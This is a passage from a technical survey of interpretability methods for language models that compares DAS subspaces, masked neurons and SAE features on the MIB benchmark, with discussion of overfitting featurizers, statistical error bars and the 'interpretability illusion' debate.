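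Even the powerful featurizer failed on an algorithm that copies the first object of the equality task into a variable and does all the comparisons afterwards. The theorem covers this algorithm because it solves the task, but every featurizer scored about 50% on it. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training data when given only 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% when given all 1.28 million.

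Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the featurizer's limited capacity, because the information seems to survive. They found no two inputs with the same hidden vector among 1.28 million. But the trained network places inputs with the same equality values very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs was about 45 times shorter than between inputs with different values. A featurizer would have to separate these nearly identical vectors to recover the first object. The result of a flexible but finite search therefore still depends on how the network organizes its information, and such a search can reject some algorithms that an unlimited one would accept.

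### Allowing only linear maps

One obvious way to limit fitting is to allow only linear featurizers. Muratore and Mathis do this in their own method, arguing that a successful non-linear alignment shows less. They add that researchers can compare the size of a linear edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

The Pythia results support this limit to some extent. The rotation's score rose roughly as the model's ability to do the task improved, whereas the eight-layer featurizer scored the same before and after learning. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear representations, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that a rotation sometimes scores higher than the model's own accuracy, which implies that even a linear featurizer can itself learn part of the task.

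Linear maps can also overfit. A linear function of 2,304 coordinates can fit any labels on up to 2,304 prompts if their vectors are linearly independent, and the colour task has only 383 training prompts that Gemma-2 answers correctly. A swap is harder to fit than a label, because the rest of the network has to respond correctly. But a linear map can still have many parameters, and the one for the answer letter has 1.3 million.

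Some networks also seem to store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Swapping the whole plane that contains the circle replaces the day, so a circle isn't necessarily a problem. A recurrent network that stores several items along the same directions at different magnitudes is harder to handle, because no choice of perpendicular directions can separate the items. Mueller and colleagues suggest that such a representation might explain the low scores for the carry. If so, a claim about a real mechanism would fail under a linear limit.

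The same size limit also leaves subspaces more freedom than heads or neurons. At a site made up of several heads' outputs, each head is a block of neurons, and any set of neurons spans a subspace. A search over subspaces of a given size therefore includes every head and every set of neurons of that size, along with infinitely many alternatives. On the pairs used for fitting, the best subspace does at least as well as the best set of neurons of that size. The subspace found by the search can still do worse on new pairs, when the search misses the best subspace, or when the neuron mask selects more coordinates than the subspace has dimensions.

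Applied strictly, the linearity limit would exclude SAEs, the most popular kind of dictionary, because the encoder's threshold makes their features non-linear. That would be odd, because the theorem's featurizer gets its power from using the algorithm's predictions, and an SAE is trained without them. A better rule would limit what is fitted to the swap results, whatever the form of the featurizer. It would allow an SAE's fixed threshold but count the mask over its features toward the limit, because the researcher fits that mask to the swaps.

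### Requiring success on new inputs

Another reply is to test every claim on new inputs, because a lookup table fails on inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues describe the featurizer in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting and argue that generalization should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis. Their experiment with separate names shows that the test can work. Mueller and colleagues build a similar check into MIB, whose private test set for indirect object identification uses names and objects absent from the public data.

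But the equality task shows that testing on new inputs is not enough. Its objects are lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly all new, and the random network still scored over 80%. Memorization can't explain that score. The featurizer probably learned to compare the objects itself, using a general rule that also works on new inputs. A random network keeps most of the information about its input, so a powerful featurizer can recover the objects, compute whether they are equal, and write the result in a form that changes the output.

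Testing on new inputs catches featurizers that have memorized their training examples. Memorization is probably the larger danger for rotations and masks, so testing on new names and new option labels is a sensible minimum. The same test is much weaker evidence for non-linear featurizers, because they may do the computation themselves in a way that also works on new inputs.

### Reporting accuracy against complexity

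Researchers could also report IIA for featurizers ranging from simple to complex, on both the trained model and a random one. In Pythia, this would show a rotation succeeding only on the trained model and an eight-layer network succeeding on both. When a featurizer scores about the same on both models, its score reflects the featurizer more than the model.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about how complex a probe should be, which they say was never settled. Some researchers controlled for how much a probe could memorize, while others plotted accuracy against complexity or measured how many bits it took to describe the probe and its errors.

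There is no agreed scale for comparing the complexity of claims about different kinds of units. Complexity could be measured in bits, but researchers would have to decide what to include. A mask that picks 16 features from an SAE dictionary of 16,384 takes about 180 bits, whereas the dictionary itself has roughly 75 million weights. Counting the whole dictionary would make SAE claims by far the most complex, while counting nothing would ignore that a larger dictionary gives the mask more to choose from. Since the SAE learned its weights without the task and can serve many tasks, counting only the selection seems more reasonable, provided that researchers report the dictionary's width.

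If the curves for two claims cross, they also don't give a single ranking. For example, if neurons do better with a small budget and subspaces with a large one, the ranking depends on which budget the reader considers fair. Sutter and colleagues accept a version of this and conclude that researchers have to choose a trade-off case by case.

### Supervised and unsupervised units

Comparing DAS with SAE features on IIA favors DAS, because only DAS learns its directions from the kind of swaps used to compute the score. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this. They call it unsurprising that DAS does best, and treat its score as a "skyline" against which to judge unsupervised methods. On this view, the gap between SAE features and DAS measures how much of the variable the dictionary fails to isolate, and is only weak evidence about whether subspaces are a better kind of unit. Comparing SAE features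 with neurons is fairer, because the same mask procedure selects both.

Scores can exceed the DAS skyline. Masked neurons beat DAS at their best layers on some variables. This can happen when a mask keeps more coordinates than DAS has dimensions, or when DAS stops at a poor solution. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings. A score just below the skyline therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary is nearly ideal.

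Unsupervised units can also score poorly because they were computed from too little data. On the answer letter in the colour questions, masked principal components average 57% in Gemma-2, while masked neurons average 84%. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples are too few to compute good components. This is plausible because 100 vectors can vary in at most 99 directions, so the remaining 2,200 or so components are arbitrary. On the science questions, which have far more data, principal components average 78% and neurons 82%. Someone who saw only the colour results might wrongly conclude that principal components are a bad unit.

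Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose comparing SAEs with a different reference, a supervised dictionary in which each feature corresponds to a known property of the prompt, such as which name is the indirect object. Like an SAE, this dictionary describes an activation as a sum of features. They compare how well the two dictionaries approximate the activations, control the model and support interpretation. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary did well on all three. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task but controlled the model less successfully.

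Comparing an SAE with the supervised dictionary can separate two explanations for the SAE's low score that DAS can't distinguish. If the supervised dictionary also scores badly, sums of features might be the wrong form for the variable. If it scores well, the form is adequate and the problem is the SAE's training. The comparison requires someone to list the relevant properties beforehand, so it suits well-understood tasks better than new ones. Makelov and colleagues also found SAEs that split a two-valued property into many small features. Limiting neurons and features to the same number would penalize such an SAE, even though the property is present in it.

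### Matching data and training

Even two methods that fit the same kind of unit can appear to differ because one had more training. Muratore and Mathis compared DAS with their own method, which also learns a linear subspace of the same size but takes its training targets from the model's own probabilities and pairs the inputs at random. On the answer position in science questions, their subspace scores 92% at its best layer in Llama-3.1, compared with 84% for the published DAS result.

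The published DAS runs used less data, only the benchmark's curated pairs, and made fewer training updates. For the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues list eight passes over about 300 pairs in batches of 64, or roughly 40 updates. Muratore and Mathis used 544 updates in their experiments on the same task at layer 17 of Gemma-2. When they gave both methods the same data and training budget, the two performed on par.

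In their other results at that layer, training on curated pairs with the algorithm's answers gave 91.4%, compared with 90.8% for random pairs over the full pool. Repeated runs varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so this difference is too small to rank the methods. The benchmark's scores come from single runs, so a one-point gap between them is weak evidence that one method is better.

The two methods don't match on the city attributes, where Muratore and Mathis's method scores below the published DAS results for every variable and model they tested. They attribute this to the model spreading its probability thinly over many possible answers. The source of the training labels can therefore matter even when the unit is the same.

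Training each method for the same number of updates may not be enough to make comparisons between units fair. A mask has to go from soft weights to on-off choices during training, and 40 updates might be enough for a rotation but not for a mask, or the other way round. It is safer to give each method the same pairs and the same number of attempts at choosing its settings, and to train each one until its validation score stops improving.

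### Controls

The simplest way to control for the size of an edit is to use equal dimensions, as Muratore and Mathis do for their own subspaces, the DAS subspaces and the random ones. Extending this control to masks requires choosing a common size. A limit of 16 neurons may be too strict if the network spreads a variable over hundreds of them. But one mask selected 1,142 neurons for the answer letter, and a subspace with that many dimensions has over 1.3 million free parameters. Scores at several sizes are more informative than a score at one, but they still don't equalize freedom, because 16 learned directions are far more adjustable than 16 chosen neurons.

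A researcher can measure that freedom directly by resetting the network's weights to random values and repeating the entire search, including the choice of site. If a method scores 80% on the random network, a score of 85% on the trained network is weak evidence. A random network answers almost nothing correctly, so the usual filter for correct answers would leave almost no pairs, and the training labels have to come from the algorithm. SAE features need a new dictionary trained on the random network's activations, because the old one was trained on activations that no longer occur.

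A wrong-algorithm control keeps the trained network but replaces the proposed algorithm with an incorrect one. The incorrect algorithm should still give the right answer on every ordinary input, since otherwise it would fail for uninteresting reasons, but it should make different predictions after a swap. In the salmon question, the answer is at position 4 in the base and position 3 in the source, so the proposed algorithm predicts C after the swap. A control could leave the base's own answer position unchanged and shift each of the other three to the next, with the last returning to the first. Position 3 would then become position 1, so the control would predict A after this swap and still answer D without one.

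A unit that holds the position perfectly would score 100% on the proposed algorithm but 33% on the control, because the two algorithms agree only on the third of MIB's pairs that leave the position unchanged. For a fitted unit, the researcher repeats the search with the control's labels. If DAS hypothetically scored 92% on the proposed algorithm and 85% on the control, most of its success would come from the search. A head that scored 75% and 33% would have a lower IIA but much better evidence that it holds the position.

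## Scoring and ranking the claims

After fixing the pairs, sites and limits on fitting, a researcher scores a claim by counting successful swaps. Ranking claims takes more care, because a gap between two scores may be due to chance. Mueller and colleagues published enough results on the answer position in Gemma-2's colour questions to work through one ranking in full.

| Swapped part | Mean over layers | Best layer | Best layer, rescaled |
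|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77% | 93% | 0.90 |
| Masked neurons | 63% | 84% | 0.76 |
| Masked principal components | 52% | 81% | 0.72 |
| Masked SAE features | 51% | 65% | 0.48 |
| Full vector | 44% | 77% | 0.66 |

The table has no row for heads because MIB tests this variable only in the residual stream.

### Rescaling against the floor

Doing nothing already scores 33% on this variable, so the last column uses

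$$
\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-f}{1-f},
$$

where $f$ is the floor. A unit gets 0 if it only matches the floor and 1 if every swap succeeds. For SAE features, the calculation is (0.65 − 0.33)/0.67, or 0.48.

When the floor is the do-nothing score $q$, the result has a simple meaning. With $c$ and $k$ again standing for the success rates on change and no-change pairs, the rescaled score equals

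$$
c-\frac{q}{1-q}\,(1-k).
$$

With $q$ at one third, the rescaled score is the success rate on change pairs minus half the share of no-change pairs that the swap disturbs. Muratore and Mathis reran DAS at layer 17 and reported each kind of pair separately. DAS succeeded on 100% of the pairs that only move the answer and 85.6% of those that also change the letters, for an average of 92.8% on change pairs. It disturbed 10.5% of the no-change pairs, which only change the letters. The rescaled score is 0.928 − 0.053, or about 0.88, compared with a raw score of 0.917.

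Rescaling makes scores for different variables easier to compare. A score of 65% is well above the floor for the answer letter, where doing nothing scores near zero. The same score is only just above the floor for a city's continent, because a random subspace already reaches 62%. Rescaling can't change the ranking of units tested on the same variable, since it applies the same formula to all of them.

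It also doesn't guarantee that the floor suits every unit. The random subspaces that scored 33% had only 16 dimensions, whereas a mask can select any number of neurons or features. A random set of a thousand neurons might change far more answers than a random 16-dimensional subspace, so the control for a mask would be a random mask of the same size.

### Error bars

How far could a score be from the value we would get with unlimited pairs? Asiaee starts with the Hoeffding bound, which works for any score between 0 and 1 as long as the trials are independent. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$, a researcher needs

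$$
n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}
$$

pairs. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, that is 738 pairs. With 125 pairs, the margin is about 12 points, and the colour questions leave only 122 after filtering. The interval for DAS then runs from 81% to 100% and the one for neurons from 72% to 96%.

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it allows for the most variable results possible. Each swap either passes or fails, so a binomial interval is also valid and usually narrower. The normal approximation gives margins of about 4.5 points for DAS, 6.5 for neurons and 8.5 for SAE features.

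Both calculations are too optimistic because the 122 pairs come from only 50 base questions, each used with up to three sources, and a swap that fails on one pair may well fail on the others from the same question. If all of a question's pairs always gave the same result, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the Hoeffding margin would be 19 points. The effective number of observations is probably between 50 and 122. Resampling whole questions instead of single pairs would give a more realistic interval.

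Repeating the training doesn't address this problem. Muratore and Mathis's repeated runs at this site varied by less than a point, but they all used the same test pairs, so the small spread shows only that training is stable. Error bars based on random seeds alone would make the ranking look much more certain than it is.

### Comparing two claims on the same pairs

Comparing two separate intervals wastes information when both units are tested on the same pairs. If both units fail on a hard pair, that pair gives no evidence about which is better. Asiaee therefore recommends a paired comparison, which averages the difference between the two units' results across all pairs.

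When results are only pass or fail, we can compare two units by counting the pairs on which they disagree. If the units were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The published averages don't show how often the units disagree, but they limit the possibilities. With all 122 pairs weighted equally, DAS passes about 113 and neurons about 102. At one extreme, neurons never succeed where DAS fails, and the disagreements split 11 to 0 in favour of DAS. At the other, neurons succeed on all nine pairs that DAS fails, and the split is 20 to 9.

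The next table gives both extremes for several comparisons. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two units were equally good.

| Comparison | Passes | Fewest disagreements | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS and neurons | 113, 102 | 11 to 0 (p = 0.001) | 20 to 9 (p = 0.06) |
| Neurons and SAE features | 102, 79 | 23 to 0 (p < 0.001) | 43 to 20 (p = 0.005) |
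| Neurons and full vector | 102, 94 | 8 to 0 (p = 0.008) | 28 to 20 (p = 0.3) |
| Neurons and principal components | 102, 99 | 3 to 0 (p = 0.25) | 23 to 20 (p = 0.8) |

Neurons beat SAE features convincingly even in the less favourable case, and tie with principal components in both cases. We would need the result on each pair to know whether the evidence that DAS beats neurons is strong or marginal. Publishing the result on each pair with a benchmark would take almost no extra effort.

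The p-values still treat the pairs as independent and each unit's layer as fixed in advance. Correcting for either would weaken the evidence.

### Correcting for many candidates

Five methods allow ten pairwise comparisons, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so a p-value here must be below 0.005 rather than 0.05. The neurons' lead over SAE features is then right at the threshold in the less favourable case, and DAS's lead over neurons is significant only in the more favourable case.

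The same correction applies to choosing the best site. With 52 candidate sites, the Hoeffding margin for 122 pairs rises from 12 to 18 points. The margin depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so relatively few extra pairs can offset the increase. A margin of 5 points that holds for all 52 sites at once needs 1,528 pairs, about twice as many as for one site. Choosing the site on separate pairs removes the need for this correction, but not for the correction for comparing methods.

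Asiaee also suggests dropping candidates as soon as they are clearly behind, which leaves more of the budget for the rest. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those that pass the test. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and suits a scan over hundreds of heads or features better than a comparison of five methods.

### Checking the score while the test runs

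Fixed intervals require the researcher to choose the number of pairs beforehand. Many researchers instead check the score after 100 pairs, check again after 500, and stop when the result seems clear. Each check adds a chance of stopping on a result that is due to luck. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each trial. There is a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true value.

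One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th trial a share of $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ so that the shares sum to one. The resulting intervals are wider. With 125 pairs, the margin is about 24 points instead of 12, and a margin of 5 points needs about 4,170 pairs instead of 738.

A second construction uses betting. Suppose the proposed accuracy is 80%, and a sceptic starts with one unit of money. Each successful swap multiplies it by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. If the accuracy really is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the sceptic expects no profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. But 32 successes in a row would bring the sceptic to 21 units, which rules out 80%. The interval contains every accuracy that such bets have not ruled out. After the same 32 successes,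 the first construction would still allow any accuracy above about 58%.

Asiaee's version adjusts the stakes as results come in, which makes the intervals narrow when results vary little. In the digit-classifying network, the betting method needed 64 trials to establish that the best compressed network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, while the first method needed 1,141.

The choice of interval can also decide whether two methods count as different. Asiaee compared merging units with keeping random ones, retaining 256 units and swapping half of the coordinates, and estimated a difference of −0.033. The Hoeffding interval ran from −0.100 to 0.034, so a researcher using it would report a tie because it includes zero. With the betting interval, which ran from −0.049 to −0.017, the researcher would report a small but real difference.

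Pairing helps the betting interval much more than the Hoeffding interval. The difference between two pass-or-fail results can be −1, 0 or 1, which is twice the range of a single result, so the Hoeffding margin doubles too. The betting interval narrows when most of the differences are zero, which happens when two units pass and fail on mostly the same pairs.

Researchers may also want to look for failures on purpose, for example by testing more swaps like those that have already failed. A plain average would then be too low. Asiaee corrects it by giving less weight to swaps that the search over-represents, and always draws some swaps from the original distribution so that no weight becomes extreme. The score then still estimates accuracy on the original distribution, but the search can require more trials. For the network that needed 64 trials, the targeted search needed 131.

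### The ranking across MIB

Mueller and colleagues report accuracy for 18 combinations of model and variable. DAS has the highest mean in 17 of them and the highest or joint highest best-layer score in 13. In four of the other five, the variable is the answer letter, which a full-vector swap transfers almost perfectly at a late layer. The fifth is the carry variable in Gemma-2.

SAE features and neurons both have scores in 16 of the combinations. Neurons have the higher mean in all 16 and the higher best-layer score in 13. In the other three, SAE features have the higher best-layer score by one point. The 16 results are not independent, because they come from two models and four tasks, but their consistency is still better evidence than any single gap.

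The Llama-3.1 results follow much the same order as Gemma-2's. The table gives mean percentages, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, colours | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position, colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter, science | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
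| Position, science | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

At the answer position in Qwen-2.5, the scores at the best layer are too close to give a ranking. DAS and principal components score 100%, and neurons and the full vector score 99%. When the full vector already behaves like the variable, choosing a smaller unit can't raise the score much.

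No type of unit has a convincing score for the carry. In Gemma-2, the best score is 44%, for both SAE features and principal components, against a floor of about 25%. Scores are higher in Llama-3.1, but they include the pairs on which copying the answer's tens digit would also succeed. The arithmetic scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper. The figures here come from the latest arXiv version, which Muratore and Mathis reproduced from the released code.

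Some of the difficulty comes from how MIB scores the output. Gemma-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, and a swap succeeds only if the whole number is right. At layer 19, Muratore and Mathis's subspace scored 46.3% by this rule. It scored 71.3% when they checked only which of two sums the model ranked higher, the one with the carry or the one without. The swap often shifted this ranking in the right direction, but the model then wrote some other number. Choosing between the two sums at random would score 50%, so 71.3% is only moderate evidence for the carry.

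Rescaling considerably changes the results for the city attributes in RAVEL. The next table gives best-layer percentages, then the scores rescaled against the best layer of a random subspace.

| Model and attribute | Random subspace | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 62 | 85 (0.61) | 71 (0.24) | 72 (0.26) | 62 (0.00) |
| Gemma-2, country | 51 | 67 (0.33) | 65 (0.29) | 56 (0.10) | 57 (0.12) |
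| Gemma-2, language | 55 | 70 (0.33) | 58 (0.07) | 59 (0.09) | 56 (0.02) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 62 | 83 (0.55) | 80 (0.47) | 72 (0.26) | 62 (0.00) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 51 | 64 (0.27) | 59 (0.16) | 57 (0.12) | 53 (0.04) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 57 | 70 (0.30) | 64 (0.16) | 57 (0.00) | 57 (0.00) |

None of the SAE features' rescaled scores exceeds 0.26, though their raw scores of 56% to 72% could be misread as meaning that they capture more than half of each attribute. Neurons score clearly higher than SAE features on country in Gemma-2 and on continent in Llama-3.1. On continent and language in Gemma-2, the two differ by only one point, which is far too small a gap to rank them using about 1,000 test pairs.

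Indirect object identification is the only task in this track with a claim about whole heads. Its squared errors need a baseline, which Muratore and Mathis provide by scoring an intervention that does nothing. That intervention has an error of 16.19 on the position variable and 5.39 on the name. On the position, a random subspace removes 64% of the baseline error, whole heads remove 85%, and masked neurons and DAS each remove 86%, so the claim about heads is almost as accurate as the claims about smaller units.

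For the name variable, whole heads remove 48% of the error, neurons 56% and DAS 61%. But Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce the DAS result. Their run had an error of 2.93 instead of the published 2.08, making DAS worse than both neurons and whole heads. The advantage of subspaces on this variable is therefore uncertain.

### Newer results

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these scores. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a non-linear function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network. The simpler extension raised the best-layer scores for Llama-3.1 from 83% to 89% on the continent, from 64% to 79% on the country and from 70% to 79% on the language. The score on the carry stayed at 65%.

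Arad and colleagues caution that an expressive featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. The two extensions scored almost the same on RAVEL, so the additional network doesn't seem to have caused the gain there. Neither entry used neurons or SAE features.

Muratore and Mathis's 2026 method also learns a subspace. Outside RAVEL and indirect object identification, its best layer matches or beats the published DAS score on all but two combinations, where it trails by about a point. This advantage disappears with matched training, so the recent gains have come mostly from training subspaces better, and they do not change the ranking of neurons and SAE features.

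In Chang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, neurons scored highest on the answer position and SAE features scored highest on the answer letter. In MIB, neurons score highest on both, so the ranking can depend on the pairs and the training even when the model, task and variable stay the same.

SAE features have also performed poorly on tests other than IIA. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) increased features for ten topics, such as coffee and chess, on open-ended prompts and checked whether the generated text mentioned the topic. They compared methods using edits that moved the hidden vector by the same distance. The logit lens, which uses the model's output matrix to treat each vocabulary token as a feature, generally worked better than SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes in the labels that people or language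 models give to SAE features.

That explanation can't account for MIB's results, because MIB chooses features by their effect on swaps and never uses labels. But it would be useful for MIB to match edit sizes too, because a mask of a thousand neurons may move the vector much further than a 16-dimensional subspace, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a better choice of unit from a larger edit.

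### The best defence of SAE features

The strongest argument for SAE features concerns the kind of variable MIB tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026) distinguish features for static information, such as facts, from pointer-like features associated with operations that depend on context. Static-information features more often have structured effects on the output, concentrated in a few directions, while the effects of pointer-like features are mostly diffuse.

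The answer position is a pointer that the model uses to look up a letter elsewhere in the prompt, whereas a city's continent is a fact. The gaps in MIB fit this distinction: at the best layer, neurons lead SAE features by an average of 13 points on the four answer-position results, but by only four points on the six RAVEL results, which concern facts. A benchmark with more factual variables might therefore show a much smaller gap. The link between the type of variable and the size of the gap is an inference, and SAE features have no clear lead in MIB even on facts.

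SAE features score 65% on the answer position, compared with 77% for swapping the full vector. An SAE mask never swaps the reconstruction error, so it can't always match the full vector the way a neuron mask can by selecting every neuron. The 65% may also reflect the particular dictionary or a badly trained mask.

Swapping every SAE feature at the layer where the full vector scores 77% could distinguish between the two explanations. A score close to 77% would mean that the dictionary contains the necessary information but the mask failed to select it. A much lower score would mean that the dictionary is missing part of the variable, and that a better dictionary might do as well as neurons.

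Poor mask training is a plausible explanation, because Mueller and colleagues used the same learning rate for every mask on this task, and an SAE mask has many more switches to set. But more data doesn't reliably help. The science questions supply about 30 times as many training pairs as the colour questions. Between the colour and science questions, the neurons' best-layer lead on the answer position falls from 19 to 10 points in Gemma-2 but rises from 8 to 15 in Llama-3.1.

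Defenders of SAEs can also argue that MIB tests them on a job they were not designed for. The benchmark supplies the variable in advance, and its masks use that variable to pick out neurons. A dictionary could instead suggest variables that nobody had thought to test, but IIA doesn't measure this. It also doesn't measure how compact an explanation is. For example, Chang and colleagues' SAE mask for the answer letter scored higher than the neuron mask, but the score doesn't reflect that it also used about a seventh as many units.

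These are good reasons to keep using SAEs to look for new hypotheses, but they don't change the result for a hypothesis a researcher already has. For the answer position in Gemma-2, masked neurons predict the effect of swaps better than features from the public dictionaries, and the gap is probably too large to be chance.

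## Checking that a high score comes from the network's normal computation

A gap in scores too large to be chance can still mislead, because a swap can produce the predicted output through a computation that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy counts such a swap as a success. If this happens more often with subspaces than with heads, subspaces will gain an advantage in score for a reason unrelated to how the network does the task.

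### Waking a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a high score can come from something other than the network's normal computation, with an example that needs only two dimensions. Suppose a site holds two numbers. The first is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect anything later in the network. The second is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every ordinary input but would affect the output if it changed.

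Let the base vector be (−1, 0) and the source vector (1, 0), and let the output equal the second number.

| Swapped part | Edited vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Subspace along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The source minus the base is (2, 0), and the part of this difference along (1, 1) is (1, 1). The subspace swap therefore turns a difference in the disconnected number into a change in the dormant one. It gives (0, 1), a vector that no ordinary input produces.

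The same thing can happen whenever the output is roughly linear. Let $w$ be the output's weights, $\Delta$ the source vector minus the base vector, and $d$ a unit vector along the swapped direction. Then

$$
\text{effect of the whole vector}=w^{\top}\Delta,\qquad \text{effect of one direction}=(w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta).
$$

The first effect is zero when the input's variation is perpendicular to the output's weights, but the second can still be large because $d$ only has to overlap with both the variation and the weights.

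The swap can give a misleading success only if the network also does the task in some other way. Makelov and colleagues' toy network receives a number x, stores (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. On ordinary inputs, the third number carries x to the output. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the subspace along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The claim that the third number carries x and the claim that this subspace does both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

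They found a weaker version of this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to learn one direction for the order of the two names in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP block. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. The block projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from its output. For comparison, they learned a direction in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how often each swap flipped the answer and how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

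| Swapped part | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part name-mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect under the equivalent test. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the block learned anything about names.

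### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion". They argue that a network's natural activations will usually vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues use the third number in the toy network as their example, since everyone agrees it carries x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the second piece alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect, so this faithful direction would count as an illusion under the test.

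The size of that loss comes from using the remaining piece at its shortened length. A subspace swap projects onto a unit vector, and rescaling the piece to unit length brings the output back to 5. But the same rescaling gives 5 for the direction along (1, 1, 0), because removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same line. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, but this result still supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in the toy example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions switch roles.

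Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction flips only about 4% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right, and they interpret this as DAS failing to find anything. On this view, interchange intervention accuracy correctly indicated this failure, and the 46.7% figure was misleading. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects of this size could together flip the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues also trained directions on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, using a single pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and that each direction probably works for no other pair.

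The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. In the two-number example, swapping along (1, −1) changes the output by −1, while swapping along (1, 1) changes it by +1. This could mean that the site contains two mechanisms that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare and circuits for particular tasks tend to involve few components. But they acknowledge that their argument depends on heads and MLP blocks being meaningful boundaries, and is weaker if researchers are allowed to mix activations across them.

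*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) weighs against the cancellation reading. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the example, the second part contributes −1 only because it undoes a change in the second number that the input never caused, so we don't need to assume a separate mechanism.

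They also trace these directions to DAS's usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the swap has moved the output as far as the source input would. Across 14 models, DAS trained with this loss exceeded the whole-vector swap on almost all tasks at the last state before the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested sites inside the six smallest models, and DAS exceeded the swap for most of those sites. Changing only the loss, to target the effect the network itself produces, removed most of the excess.

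Applying this result to accuracy requires care. Tanyel and Ayvaz study tasks where the expected output is the source's own answer. For the position variable in the multiple-choice questions, the expected output often differs from the source's answer, so a good subspace should beat a full-vector swap. Accuracy also ignores any extra effect once the answer has changed, so an excess inflates accuracy mainly on pairs where the network's own effect would have been too small to change the answer.

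### Activations outside the natural distribution

The vector (0, 1) in the first example is off-distribution: ordinary inputs never produce it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how often real interventions produce such vectors. They tested adding the average difference in activations between two classes of input, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. All three moved the activations of 7- or 8-billion-parameter language models away from their natural distribution. They measured this shift with earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

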